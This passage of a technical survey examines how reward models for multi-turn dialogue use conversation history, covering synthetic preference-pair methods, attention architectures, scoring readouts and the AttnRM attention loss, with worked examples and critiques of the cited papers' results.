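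The labelling rules have two weaknesses that the filter does not remove. The first is that four of the eight off-topic comparisons make the example's own rejected reply the winner, so the satay recipe beats the cover letter in the allergic child's conversation. If the rejected reply is unsafe, the model learns to prefer it to a harmless irrelevant one, and the ties can label a safe and an unsafe reply as equal. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and propose screening the new pairs with a separate safety model or with AI feedback. The second weakness is that the pairs teach the model to favour replies that stay on topic, but hardly ever to use earlier details such as an allergy, because the final query is nearly always enough to reject a reply about bicycle tyres.

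Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, call such augmentation coarse and add pairs that stay on topic. A language model names qualities that matter for the question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites a reply to improve or worsen one of them while changing little else. The reply and its rewrite form a new pair. Srivastava and colleagues also place original and rewritten pairs under unrelated questions and label them as ties, so that training doesn't reward a preference for length when a clearer rewrite is also longer. They report gains of up to 5.4 percent in average RewardBench accuracy over standard baselines. The rewrites are harder to judge than off-topic replies, but a factual error is an error under most questions, so these pairs can teach a model what makes a good reply without teaching it much about the conversation. *DynaCF* (2026)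 has the same limitation, though it takes less compute because it uses fixed rules instead of a language model to alter surface cues in chosen replies while preserving their main content.

### Reversing the label under a stated criterion

Pitis and colleagues also built a training set of RPR reversals, the kind of item that produced the 81 percent failure rate. In RPR, "context" means a criterion or scenario that the developer supplies with the prompt, not the dialogue history.

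For example, the prompt "Explain how vaccines work" could have a short reply that compares the immune system to a guard dog and a longer one that covers antigens and memory cells. The short reply is better if the criterion is that a ten-year-old can follow the explanation, and the longer one is better if the criterion is that it prepares a nursing student for an exam. The training set contains the pair under both criteria.

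The loss shows why this is effective. Let B be the context-free part of the score gap and K the context-dependent part, as in the test for reversals. The two versions together contribute

loss = −log σ(K + B) − log σ(K − B)

For any K, this loss is smallest when B is zero. If K is zero, meaning the criterion has no effect on the gap, the loss cannot fall below 1.39. In the peanut example, B was 2.5 and K was 1, which gives a loss of 1.73. Removing the context-free lead while keeping K at 1 would reduce the loss to 0.63, and only a larger K could reduce it further. Unlike the off-topic ties, reversals therefore train the model both to shrink B and to increase K.

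Pitis and colleagues support this approach with a bound on a reward model's error. They assume that a prompt x leaves open which of several contexts z applies, with probabilities p(z), and that the correct score gap Δ between two replies is the average of the gaps Δ_z in the individual contexts. The model in effect uses its own probabilities q(z) and gaps D_z, which produce an overall gap D. Subtracting one average from the other, then adding and subtracting the sum of p(z)·D_z, gives

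Δ − D = Σ p(z)·(Δ_z − D_z) + Σ (p(z) − q(z))·D_z

Taking absolute values turns this into the bound:

|Δ − D| ≤ Σ p(z)·|Δ_z − D_z| + Σ |D_z|·|p(z) − q(z)|

The first sum is the error in judging the replies within each context. The second is the error in inferring which context applies, and it matters most in contexts where the model rates the replies very differently.

Suppose the person asking about vaccines is a child with probability 0.7 and a nursing student with probability 0.3. The guard dog answer should score 2 points higher than the alternative for the child and 2 points lower for the student. The model instead assigns probabilities of 0.4 to the child and 0.6 to the student, with gaps of 1.5 and −1. The correct overall gap is 0.8 and the model's is 0, so the error is 0.8. The bound on this error is 1.4, with 0.65 from judging within contexts and 0.75 from inferring the context. If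 the prompt states who is asking, the second term disappears. Standard training never produces explicit probabilities q(z), so the bound is more a way to reason about errors than a quantity to measure.

RPR has 10,167 paired items for training and 1,000 for testing, with no prompts in common. Pitis and colleagues designed the generation process to avoid ambiguous labels, which they say made the items rather easy. They fine-tuned the Mistral-based 7B reward model on about 34,000 examples from both versions of RPR and from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The table compares the fine-tuned model with the original and with GPT-4 Turbo as a judge that scores each reply separately. All figures are percent agreement with the dataset's labels.

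| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPR with criteria | 86.7 | 98.5 | 90.1 |
| RPR with scenarios | 74.9 | 96.2 | 74.8 |
| Multifaceted Bench | 67.9 | 78.7 | 64.0 |
| RewardBench, no added context | 81.8 | 83.8 | 82.4 |
| RewardBench, added context | 83.3 | 87.1 | 82.1 |
| Chatbot Arena, user wants bad answers (lower is better) | 64.8 | 51.8 | 39.3 |

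The first two rows use the same kind of data as the training set, so near-perfect results there are weak evidence about other uses. Multifaceted Bench is better evidence because the fine-tuned model gained almost 11 points on it without training on it. This benchmark pairs replies to the same prompt that follow different system prompts (standing instructions from a developer). Accuracy on RewardBench with no added context also rose slightly, so learning to follow criteria did not make the model worse at ordinary comparisons.

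The last row shows that the fine-tuned model only partly follows an instruction to prefer bad answers. With no added instruction in the prompt, it agrees with the original Chatbot Arena labels 77 percent of the time. If it fully followed the instruction, agreement should fall to about 23 percent, but it falls only to 52 percent.

In a conversation, the model has to work out the criterion from what the user has said or done, and one experiment comes closer to this task. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the test set according to five invented user profiles. It then inferred each profile from a few labelled pairs, and the fine-tuned reward model judged new pairs with the inferred profile as context. Average agreement with the labels was 53 percent with no profile, 64 percent with a profile inferred from two pairs, 76 percent with one inferred from 32 pairs, and 80 percent with the true profile. Inferring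 the profile from 32 pairs therefore lowered agreement by only 4 points, while the reward model still disagreed with 20 percent of the labels when it had the true profile.

Some of those 20 points may come from errors in the labels. When GPT-4 Turbo scored the replies one at a time under the true profiles, it agreed with only 74 percent of its own labels. The human check of RPR did not cover the profiles, so a developer who generates labels from long descriptions of a user would need a separate check.

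### Simulating conversations that go wrong at every turn

MUSIC (multi-step instruction contrast) creates pairs of conversations that diverge several turns before the end. Li and colleagues use Gemini 1.5 Pro to write both the user and assistant turns.

1. Take a conversation from an existing dataset, keep a random number of its opening turns, and copy them into two branches.
2. In each branch, have the simulated user write the next message.
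3. In the chosen branch, have the assistant answer that message.
4. In the rejected branch, have the assistant write a modified instruction that is closely related to the user's message but differs in meaning, and then a good answer to the modified version.
5. Add the user's original message and the answer to the branch, discard the modified instruction, and repeat for up to five turns.

Suppose a user asks for a running plan for beginners. The chosen branch gives her one, while the rejected branch answers a hidden request for a plan for runners returning from injury. When she then asks how to warm up, the rejected branch explains how to cool down. Each rejected answer reads well but slightly misses her question.

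These negatives are much harder than replies about bicycle tyres, because topic and general quality no longer separate the two branches. The same model writes both, which helps to keep their style similar. *TurnWise* (2026) instead builds its multi-turn DPO pairs by taking the chosen replies from a strong model and the rejected ones from a weak one, for example GPT-4.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. This method is simple and its labels are probably right on average, but a reward model trained on such pairs could learn to recognise the stronger model's style. MUSIC has a milder version of this problem, because the assistant works from an ordinary chat prompt in one branch and from a two-part writing task in the other. Training a model on the replies alone would show whether this difference in prompts leaves a detectable trace.

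However, MUSIC does not clearly produce pairs whose labels depend on the earlier conversation. Its rejected answers come from a prompt for a poor response to the user's last message, with no instruction to contradict anything earlier. The last answer in the rejected branch is therefore wrong for that branch's own final query, and a reward model could still label the pair correctly without using anything before that query.

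Also unlike an ordinary pair, the two branches have different histories and final queries, so the term a(x) no longer cancels in the training loss. The model can then lower the loss by giving low scores to any conversation that has already gone badly, including one in which the simulated user has begun to repeat or correct herself. That may be useful for grading whole conversations, but it doesn't help with best-of-N selection, where all the candidates follow the same history.

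Li and colleagues started with the Skywork preference dataset, which consists mostly of single-turn pairs and of multi-turn pairs that differ only in the last turn. After removing conversations longer than 2,048 tokens, they had about 73,000 original pairs and 31,000 synthetic ones. They trained two standard reward models from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, one on the original pairs and one on both sets.

For the main test, Li and colleagues took 1,000 opening prompts from Anthropic HH and UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user for three turns. At each turn, the Gemma assistant wrote 2, 4 or 8 candidate replies, and the reward model chose which one to use. Gemini 1.5 Pro then compared the complete conversations in pairs, judging each pair twice with the order swapped. Conversations guided by the MUSIC-trained model won more often than those guided by the baseline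 on both sets of prompts, and the advantage generally grew with the number of candidates. Conversations guided by either reward model clearly beat those in which the assistant gave its most likely reply. The researchers present the win rates in a chart but don't give the size of the differences in the text.

RewardBench, which has mostly single-turn pairs, served to check for side effects.

| Training data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
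|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 91.9 | 83.8 | 88.4 | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| Skywork and MUSIC | 91.6 | 85.1 | 89.7 | 82.5 | 87.2 |

The synthetic pairs did no harm here, and the reasoning score improved by almost 4 points. Li and colleagues suspect that practice with coherent conversations carries over to judging the steps of an argument. A simpler possibility is that the baseline overfit. Both models trained on 160,000 pairs (2,500 steps of 64), so the baseline made 2.2 passes over the original data, while the model with synthetic pairs made only 1.5 passes over its larger set.

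The claim that contrasts must span several turns also lacks a direct test. A control would apply the same altered-instruction method to the last turn alone and add the same number of pairs. Without that control, harder negatives at any position could explain the improvement.

Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the synthetic conversations, simulated the user in the test and judged the outcome, so a reward model that had learned Gemini's preferences would score well whether or not people shared them. The judge's instructions mention relevance, accuracy, depth and similar qualities, but not consistency with earlier turns. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on simulated users and judges, and they recommend tests with human annotation.

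Generation also takes many model calls. Each turn requires two user messages and two assistant answers, so a five-turn pair needs 20 calls, and 31,000 pairs can need up to 620,000. Borrowing replies from other conversations needs no generation, though it made the training set more than three times as large.

### Making the history decide

A developer who wants a reward model to use earlier details such as the peanut allergy can train it on history reversals like those in the test protocol, where only an earlier turn differs. In the vaccine example, the user would mention her ten-year-old or her nursing exam in the first message, discuss something else for a few turns, and then ask how vaccines work. None of the three training sets above has this form. Training losses that contrast contexts could use the same data.

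Existing conversations are harder to use, because someone has to establish that the history matters to the label. *HorizonBench* (2026), a benchmark on preferences that change over long conversations, uses a filter that developers could adapt. Five language models answer each five-option question without the conversation history, and the question stays in the benchmark only if all five are wrong. This filter would discard too many preference pairs if applied unchanged. If only the history determined the right answer and the models guessed independently, all five would be wrong on 33 percent of five-option questions but only 3 percent of two-option questions. It makes more sense to keep the preference pairs on which several models without the history are right about half the time.

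Another way to obtain reversals is to edit labels in the history. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) studies reward models that receive a user's earlier preference pairs as context. Its counterfactual test swaps the chosen and rejected labels in some of those pairs while keeping the new prompt and its two replies the same. The test keeps only the cases where rules from the dataset confirm that the swap reverses the correct answer. This method avoids asking a language model to invent a second user, but it works only where the data have explicit rules that link past choices to new ones. Most dialogue has no such rules, so people would have to check the labels.

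Training only on conversations in which an early fact decides which reply is better could produce a reward model with the opposite fault of applying the fact everywhere. *PairPref* (2026) measures this fault in language models that store user preferences. It pairs situations in which a remembered preference should guide the answer with situations in which it should not, and a model that always or never uses the preference scores zero. Training data for reward models could include the same contrast. For example, the mother of the allergic child might later ask for a sauce for a dinner with colleagues, and say that her son will be at his grandparents' and nobody at the table has an allergy. The satay recipe may then be the better reply.

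## Choosing an architecture that can use the conversation

A reward model's architecture determines which tokens can influence its score, by what route, and with how much computation. If a detail in the conversation can't influence the score, even good preference pairs can't teach the model to use it. In nearly every design, the whole conversation can influence the score in principle. The designs differ more in what the model tends to learn from the data and how much computation it takes to run.

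### Causal or bidirectional attention

A causal mask hides only later tokens, so the reply and the last token can attend to the whole conversation. Zang gets this backwards, arguing that the mask prevents interaction with preceding tokens and so makes a reward model neglect early text and focus on the end of the sequence.

The evidence for the claim is a masking experiment on HH-RLHF. Zang divided each test sequence, including both context and reply, into ten equal stages and masked them in order from the front. Accuracy stayed stable at first and dropped sharply after 80 percent. The experiment resembles the deletion test of Dou and colleagues and shows that early text has little effect on this reward model. It doesn't show that the causal attention mask is responsible, because it has no bidirectional reward model for comparison. A bidirectional model trained on the same data might also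 learn to rely on the end of the conversation, where most of the relevant information is.

The mask does restrict the context tokens, which can't attend to later ones. Suppose a user gives a budget of £500 and raises it to £900 two turns later. In a causal model, the representation of "£500" can't reflect the change, so the model has to account for it at later tokens. In a bidirectional model, "£500" can attend to the correction, and its representation can change. This might make corrections and references easier to handle, but a causal model can still handle them.

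A developer can convert a decoder instead of starting from an encoder such as BERT. *DMRetriever* (2025), a family of search models for disaster management, replaces the causal mask with a matrix of ones, which lets every token attend to every other. Further training teaches the model to predict randomly hidden tokens from the text on both sides. The largest model converted this way has 7.6 billion parameters.

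Bidirectional attention takes more compute than causal attention when a reward model scores many replies to one conversation. With a causal mask, earlier representations don't change when new tokens follow, as *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) points out, so the model can process the conversation once and reuse the result. To score 16 replies of 300 tokens to a conversation of 3,000 tokens, it processes 3,000 + 16 × 300 = 7,800 tokens. A bidirectional model has to process the conversation again with each reply, which takes 16 × 3,300 = 52,800 tokens. Encoders also tend to be small and to have shorter context windows. ModernBERT, a recent encoder, accepts up to 8,192 tokens, and its large version has 395 million parameters, according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025).

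An encoder–decoder model is a compromise in which the encoder reads the context bidirectionally, once for all candidates, and the decoder reads each reply causally. Extra cross-attention layers let each reply token attend to the encoded context. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) gives the computation for cross-attention as proportional to the product of the context and reply lengths. Cross-attention has its own softmax, so the weights over the context add up to 1 whatever the reply contains. The reply therefore can't draw attention away from the context, although later layers can still learn to ignore the cross-attention output. A turn-level encoder would compress each turn into one vector, which reduces the computation for long histories but could easily lose a detail like the allergy.

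There appear to be no controlled comparisons of these designs for reward modelling. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) provides paired encoders and decoders in six size classes that could be used for one, but tests them on retrieval and general language understanding. Training both members of a pair on the same preference data and comparing them on history reversals would isolate the effect of the mask.

### Scoring replies separately or together

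A standard reward model scores each reply in a separate run. Wu (2025) calls this pointwise scoring in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of reward models. It allows no attention between replies, which Zang considers a second cause of poor judgments. A pairwise model reads the context and both replies as one input and picks the better one.

Joint reading plausibly makes it easier to find the relevant parts of the conversation. A model that sees both sauces can compare them, find that only one contains peanuts, and check the conversation for anything that bears on peanuts. A model that reads the satay recipe alone has to check it against everything the user has said, because it has no second recipe to show which details differ.

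Zang's illustration of this is weak. In a single customer-service example, a reward model that judged correctly had strongly negative values between conflicting words in the two replies, such as "expedited" and "wait", and one that judged wrongly did not. But softmax weights are never negative, and a standard reward model scores the two replies separately. The values must come from a calculation outside the scoring, so they can't show what produced the scores.

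*Tiny Reward Models* (2025), which tests small encoders, offers better evidence. The most successful version reads the prompt and both replies, then fills in a masked word that names the better reply. It clearly outperformed two pointwise designs, one that pools the hidden states and one that labels individual tokens. However, the designs differ in task format as well as in the number of replies they read, and the encoders had already learned to fill in masked words in pretraining, which may explain some of the gain.

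Reading both replies together does not make a model use the conversation either. Liu and colleagues' model reads both replies at once, yet when trained on ordinary preference pairs it did little better than guessing on Chat Hard. Such a model can also compare the replies' lengths directly, without using the conversation.

The output is harder to use as well. Let g(x, A, B) be the log-odds that reply A is better than reply B. For a standard reward model, g is r(x, A) − r(x, B), so swapping the replies only changes the sign. A joint model may favour whichever reply comes first. With a causal mask the two positions aren't even equivalent, since the second reply can attend to the first but not the reverse. Running both orders removes the preference for a position:

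g_fair = ½ [ g(x, A, B) − g(x, B, A) ]

A pairwise model may still prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. Comparing every pair of 16 candidates in both orders takes 240 runs, while pointwise scoring takes 16. Reinforcement learning also needs a reward for a single reply. Comparing each candidate with one fixed reference reply gives that reward in one run per candidate, but the reward then depends on the reference.

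### Reading out the score

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared the standard linear layer with the reward that a DPO-trained language model defines implicitly:

r(x, y) = β ln [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here π is the trained model, π_ref is the model it started from, and β is a constant. They trained both kinds from the same six language models, with the same data and loss. The linear layer was usually more accurate on paraphrased or translated replies, but the implicit reward did as well or better on mathematics and code. They conclude that the implicit reward depends more on the particular tokens in a reply. Their experiments show that changing only the readout can change what a reward model learns, though they don't test how reward models use the conversation. A developer who reuses a DPO-trained policy as a reward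 model should therefore run the reversal tests on it separately.

Another option is to average the hidden states of all tokens before the linear layer. In a causal model this has an odd effect. The states of the n context tokens are the same for every reply, because they can't attend to it. If S(x) is the sum of the linear layer's outputs on those tokens, and R(x, y) is the sum over the m tokens of the reply, then

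r(x, y) = [ S(x) + R(x, y) ] / (n + m)

S(x) cancels in the gap between two replies' scores only if the replies have the same length. For example, if S(x) = 200 and the context has 100 tokens, S(x) adds 1.0 to the score of a 100-token reply and 0.5 to that of a 300-token reply, so the shorter reply gains half a point regardless of its content. Averaging over the reply tokens alone avoids this, and those tokens can still carry information from the conversation. In a bidirectional model, the context states depend on the reply, so averaging over all tokens makes more sense.

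A learned weighting lets some positions count more than others. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, designed one for simulated robots. People compare two recordings of a robot's behaviour, each a sequence of H states and actions. A causal transformer reads a recording and produces a vector for every step. The preference attention layer turns each vector into a query q_t, a key k_t and, in place of the usual value vector, a single number r_t. The score of the recording is

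score = Σ_t w_t · r_t, where w_t = (1/H) Σ_i softmax_t(q_i · k_t)

Each step i distributes a total weight of 1 over all the steps, and w_t is the average weight that step t receives. The value r_t depends only on what happened up to step t, but w_t depends on the whole recording because this last layer has no causal mask. The score is the weighted sum of the values. Suppose three steps have values of 0.5, 0.2 and −3, and the robot falls over in the last one. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the score is −1.66, compared with −0.77 under equal weights. The scores then go into the Bradley–Terry loss.

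On four maze tasks, robots trained with this reward model scored 49.4 on average. The average was 24.3 with a recurrent network that adds up rewards with equal weight, 20.2 with a model that sees only the current step, and 58.8 with the true task reward. On object manipulation, the advantage over the single-step model was much smaller, 74.7 to 72.8. These comparisons change both the network and the weighting, so they don't isolate the effect of the weighting. During reinforcement learning, Kim and colleagues used only the current step's r_t and left the weights out.

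They tested the layer on control tasks, not dialogue, and it has not become a standard readout for dialogue reward models. Applied directly to dialogue, the layer would give "allergic" in the history the same value r_t whatever reply follows, and only its weight could change. If the value is negative, extra weight on it rightly lowers the score of the satay recipe, but also lowers the score of a reply that mentions the allergy in order to avoid peanuts. It would probably work better to take the values from the reply tokens, which have already attended to the conversation, and learn weights for those.

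### Writing criteria or a critique first

A generative reward model writes text before it gives a verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) expresses this as a product, with c for the critique and l for the preference label:

P(c, l | x, A, B) = P(c | x, A, B) · P(l | x, A, B, c)

Writing a critique before the verdict can help the model use the conversation history, because the critique can restate an early fact close to the verdict. Once the critique says that the child is allergic to peanuts, the model can attend to that statement a few tokens back. Some training methods supervise only the label, while others also supervise the critique. With two possible labels, a critique that ignores the conversation still leads to the correct label half the time by chance, so supervising the label alone only weakly teaches the model to look for the allergy.

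Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, have a language model write criteria for each request and then score replies on them. The total is a weighted sum,

S(x, y) = Σ_j β_j · s_j(x, y)

where s_j is the score on criterion j and β_j is its weight. For the sauce, a heavily weighted criterion such as "contains no peanuts" would put the satay recipe last however well it did on detail. But the model can write that criterion only if it sees the earlier turns and recognises that they matter. Gupta and colleagues derive the criteria from the user's prompt, so "context-aware" in their title means that the criteria change with the request. A developer could give the criteria writer the whole conversation and check, on history reversals, whether the deciding fact appears in the list.

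The method has a one-pass and a two-pass version. In the one-pass version, the model writes new criteria each time it scores a reply, so two replies to the same prompt may be scored on different criteria. In the two-pass version, it writes the criteria once and applies them to every reply. The two-pass version did better with GPT-4o in almost every part of RewardBench.

The gains over simpler prompts vary a lot. These are the accuracies on Chat Hard, where the better reply is difficult to identify.

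| Model | Plain prompt | Fixed judging criteria | Generated criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.9 | 67.7 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 80.4 | 82.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.8 | 65.6 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 78.0 |

Two of the four models did better with the plain prompt, although Gupta and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. The 20-point jump for GPT-4o mini, which puts it above the larger GPT-4o, needs replication. On safety and reasoning, all four models scored highest with generated criteria, by 0.6 to 2.3 points over fixed criteria. The theoretical argument adds little. Gupta and colleagues prove that a reward model has a lower error when all its criteria are relevant than when some are not, but they assume that the generated criteria are the relevant ones.

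Generating criteria also takes many tokens, and the criteria can differ from run to run. To reduce the cost, Gupta and colleagues trained Llama 2 models to imitate GPT-4 at both steps. The 13B version scored 83.8 percent on HHH Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, while GPT-4o with generated criteria scored 93.3 percent.

A reward model for spoken dialogue uses the history explicitly. In the *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026), StepFun's audio team describes a 32B model that listens to speech and answers in text. Its reward model reads the full dialogue history H, the policy's reply y, a reference reply y_ref and, for some examples, a supplied rubric c, which is a list of requirements:

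g = R(H, y, y_ref; c), reward = φ(g)

The judgment g has several levels, from much worse than the reference to much better, and φ turns the level into a number, so a comparison can produce a reward for a single reply. The choice of reference still matters, because if nearly all replies are much better than the reference, or nearly all are much worse, they get about the same reward.

On Audio MultiChallenge, which tests memory, retained instructions and consistency over several turns, the trained system scored 41.2, up from 24.6 for its predecessor. Gemini 3 Pro scored 66.4. The new system also had additional audio training and supervised training on multi-turn conversations. The team reported no results for a version with a different reward model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the history-reading reward.

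### Long inputs

A reward model needs a context window long enough for the conversation, but it may still judge badly within that window. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces Long-RewardBench, which tests how well models judge replies when inputs are up to 128,000 tokens long. Its items are mostly questions about long documents, summaries and code, not dialogues. Tang and colleagues created some of the worse replies by removing relevant passages from a model's input or adding distracting ones.

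They first tested four generative reward models on two kinds of question. Most did well on inputs under 1,000 tokens, but all four fell below 50 percent by 4,000 tokens, and Llama 3.3 70B got 0 percent on one kind at 128,000. Each item has two options, so a model that ignored the document would get about half right. The models scored lower because they often broke the required answer format or gave an explanation that contradicted their verdict. On a broader set of tasks, not every model declined. Between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B fell from 75 to 37 percent, while Qwen2.5 72B rose from 61 to 81 percent.

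Tang and colleagues address this with two stages of training. The first is supervised fine-tuning on judgments of long inputs. Because even strong models judge long inputs unreliably, they pick out the relevant passages, have a strong model judge the replies from those alone, and then put the discarded text back around them. The second stage uses a variant of DPO that favours judgments whose explanation and verdict agree. To label the data for this stage, several models score each reply separately, and a vote selects the most and least consistent judgments. Training an 8B model takes under 4 billion tokens and at most 36 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

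The table gives pairwise accuracy, averaged with equal weight over the benchmark's seven task types. The scalar models went through only the second stage of training, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

| Reward model | Output | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | Text | 39.2 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Text | 41.9 | 61.3 |
| Selene Mini 8B | Text | 58.0 | 62.5 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | Score | 58.3 | 59.3 |
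| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Score | 72.8 | 72.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text | 58.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Text | 64.5 | – |

The generative models that improved most had started below chance, so much of their gain probably comes from giving valid and consistent answers. A scalar model can't make formatting errors, and Skywork-Reward-V2 beat every generative model before any of this training. On these pairs, Qwen2.5 72B remains ahead of all of Tang and colleagues' generative models, although they say their 8B models outperform 70B ones.

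That claim rests on an overall average that includes best-of-N ranking scores, which are hard to interpret. Tang and colleagues define the ranking score as the share of replies in the correct position. Under that definition, random orderings of two, three and four replies would average 50, 33 and 25 percent. But the paper lists chance as 50, 16.7 and 4.2 percent, which are the probabilities of getting the entire order right.

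The labelling method could also work for history reversals. People could label a short version of each conversation, and a developer could then add the unrelated turns. The label stays valid as long as those turns don't change which reply is better.

### The options side by side

A causal scalar model with a long enough context window is the sensible starting point for reinforcement learning. It gives each reply a reusable score, it can process a conversation once when scoring many candidate replies, and a model of this kind did best on the long documents. Generative judges are easier to justify for labelling preference data offline, where speed matters less and people can check the written reasons.

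| Design | Access to the context | Inference cost | Output | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model, last-token readout | Reply and last token can attend to all of it | Low, with one pass over the context for all candidates | Score | Can miss changes in context; strong on long documents |
| Bidirectional encoder | Context and reply attend to each other | A full pass over the context for every reply | Score or comparison | No controlled comparison for reward models identified |
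| Encoder–decoder with cross-attention | Reply attends to a context encoded in both directions | One context pass, plus cross-attention for each reply | Score | Untested here for dialogue rewards |
| Joint reading of two replies | Both replies available when the model consults the context | Up to 240 runs for 16 candidates | Comparison | Promising in small encoders; doesn't prevent reliance on surface features |
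| Preference attention | Learned weights over all positions | One small extra layer | Weighted score | Simulated robots only |
| Generated criteria | Whatever the criteria writer receives | Many generated tokens | Text and scores | Mixed on hard chat pairs; better on safety and reasoning |
| History-reading judge with a reference reply | Full history, with an optional rubric | One judgment per candidate | Relative level turned into a reward | Large gain for a whole spoken-dialogue system, with no separate test |
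| Generative judge with long-context training | Up to 128,000 tokens | Long input plus written explanation | Text and verdict | Large gains from a low start, on documents |

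## Rewarding attention to relevant parts of the context

In a causal reward model, the last token can attend to the whole conversation, but the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't specify where it should attend. An auxiliary objective, added to the loss as an extra term, can specify this. Dou and colleagues, whose standard reward model reacted little to changes in the context, added such a term in a method they called AttnRM. The term rewards attention from the last token to passages that another language model has marked as relevant to the choice between the two replies.

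In GPT-4o's evaluations, policies trained with AttnRM did better than those trained with a standard reward model on all three tasks in the paper. But the paper's formulas contain errors that a developer has to correct before implementing the method.

### Finding the relevant segments

The first step, done before training, is the same labelling used to find where relevant information appears in HH-RLHF. Contexts with more than 300 tokens are divided into tenths. For each segment, a language model called the verifier reads the full context and both replies, writes out its reasoning, and answers "yes" or "no" when asked if the segment is key to the quality of the replies. The tokens in all the "yes" segments form the set c*.

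The main experiments use GPT-4o as the verifier, and one variant uses Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which a developer can run locally. Each preference pair needs ten calls, each containing the whole conversation. For HH-RLHF, the total could reach 1.6 million calls if all the contexts were long enough. The trained reward model runs without the verifier and needs no more compute than a standard one.

The verifier has an easier task than the reward model because it sees both replies, while the reward model has to connect the satay recipe with the allergy from a single reply. The verifier's prompt also labels one reply good and the other bad, so the verifier may select segments that justify those labels even when they are wrong.

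Cutting the context by length ignores where turns and sentences begin and end. In a context of 600 tokens, each segment has 60 tokens, and the sentence about the allergy takes up perhaps eight. The whole segment goes into c*, so training also rewards attention to the surrounding words. The paper also does not specify how to handle shorter contexts, or contexts with no relevant segment, where an average over c* is undefined. The simplest choice is to train on those pairs with the preference loss alone.

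### The attention terms

Let Q_eos be the last token's query vector in layer l, K_i the key vector of context token i in the same layer, and d_k the dimension of both. The score of token i in that layer is

A_i^l = Q_eos · K_i / √d_k

Attention strength, Z, is the average score over the L layers and over the tokens in c*:

Z = (1/|c*|) Σ_i (1/L) Σ_l A_i^l

Dou and colleagues noticed that a model can raise Z by giving very high scores to a few tokens, which may be useful only on the training set. They therefore penalise disparity, J, the standard deviation of the tokens' scores:

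J = √( (1/|c*|) Σ_i [ (1/L) Σ_l A_i^l − Z ]² )

The full loss for a preference pair is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) ) − (β/2)(Z_chosen + Z_rejected) + (γ/2)(J_chosen + J_rejected)

with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2. Z_chosen is the strength when the model reads the context with the chosen reply, and Z_rejected is the strength with the rejected one. The context's keys are the same in both runs, since context tokens can't attend to the reply, so the two values differ only through the last token's query. The formulas don't mention attention heads. Averaging the scores over the heads is the obvious way to fill that gap.

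In a model with one layer, the relevant context might be four tokens, "allergic", "to", "peanuts" and "and", with scores of 3, 1, 3 and 1. Their average is 2, so Z = 2. Each score is 1 away from the average, so J = 1. If Z and J have these values for both replies and the chosen reply's reward is 1.2 points higher, the preference loss is 0.26, and the full loss is 0.26 − 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = −0.54.

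### Raw scores are not attention shares

Dou and colleagues write that AttnRM calculates the softmax attention on the relevant segments and maximises its average, but A is the raw score that goes into the softmax. This matters because a softmax depends only on the differences between scores, as *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) proves. Adding 5 to every score multiplies every exponential by about 148, and this factor cancels when the softmax divides by the sum of the exponentials.

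The table adds a start marker and a reply, treated as one token, to the example.

| Token | Raw score | Attention share | Raw score plus 5 | Attention share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 4 | 0.507 | 9 | 0.507 |
| allergic | 3 | 0.187 | 8 | 0.187 |
| to | 1 | 0.025 | 6 | 0.025 |
| peanuts | 3 | 0.187 | 8 | 0.187 |
| and | 1 | 0.025 | 6 | 0.025 |
| Reply | 2 | 0.069 | 7 | 0.069 |

In both cases, the context's attention share is 0.42 and the model computes exactly the same reward. However, Z rises from 2 to 7 while J stays at 1, and the full loss falls from −0.54 to −3.04. Conversely, if only the start marker's score rises, from 4 to 6, the context's share drops to 0.10 while Z stays at 2.

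A network can produce such a shift by adding one fixed vector to all the keys, which changes every score by the same amount. *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) and *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) both conclude for this reason that a bias in the keys has no effect on attention. Llama models have no such bias, but if the tokens' hidden states share a common component, the key projection can have much the same effect. Nothing limits the size of the shift, because the reward for a higher Z never levels off, unlike the preference loss, which does so once the model orders a pair correctly by a wide margin.

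Judging by the paper's other numbers, the experiments do seem to have used raw scores. Suppose c* contains 100 tokens and the last token gives them all of its attention. The average share per token is then 0.01, and with β = 0.5 the strength term is 0.005, compared with a preference loss of 0.69 for a model that can't tell the replies apart. A term that small could hardly have made the difference that Dou and colleagues report. Alternatively, they may have added up the shares instead of averaging them, which would avoid the problem. They don't appear to have released the code that would settle the question, and the paper's official entry in the ACL Anthology has only a PDF.

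Whatever the code computes, attention shares did rise. Dou and colleagues compared the last token's attention in the two reward models on a random sample from the RMB benchmark. Averaged over all the layers, their maps give these shares:

| Part of the input | Standard reward model | AttnRM |
|---|---|---|
| First four fifths of the context | 10% | 23% |
| Last fifth of the context | 3% | 11% |
| Marker tokens | 74% | 52% |
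| Reply | 12% | 15% |

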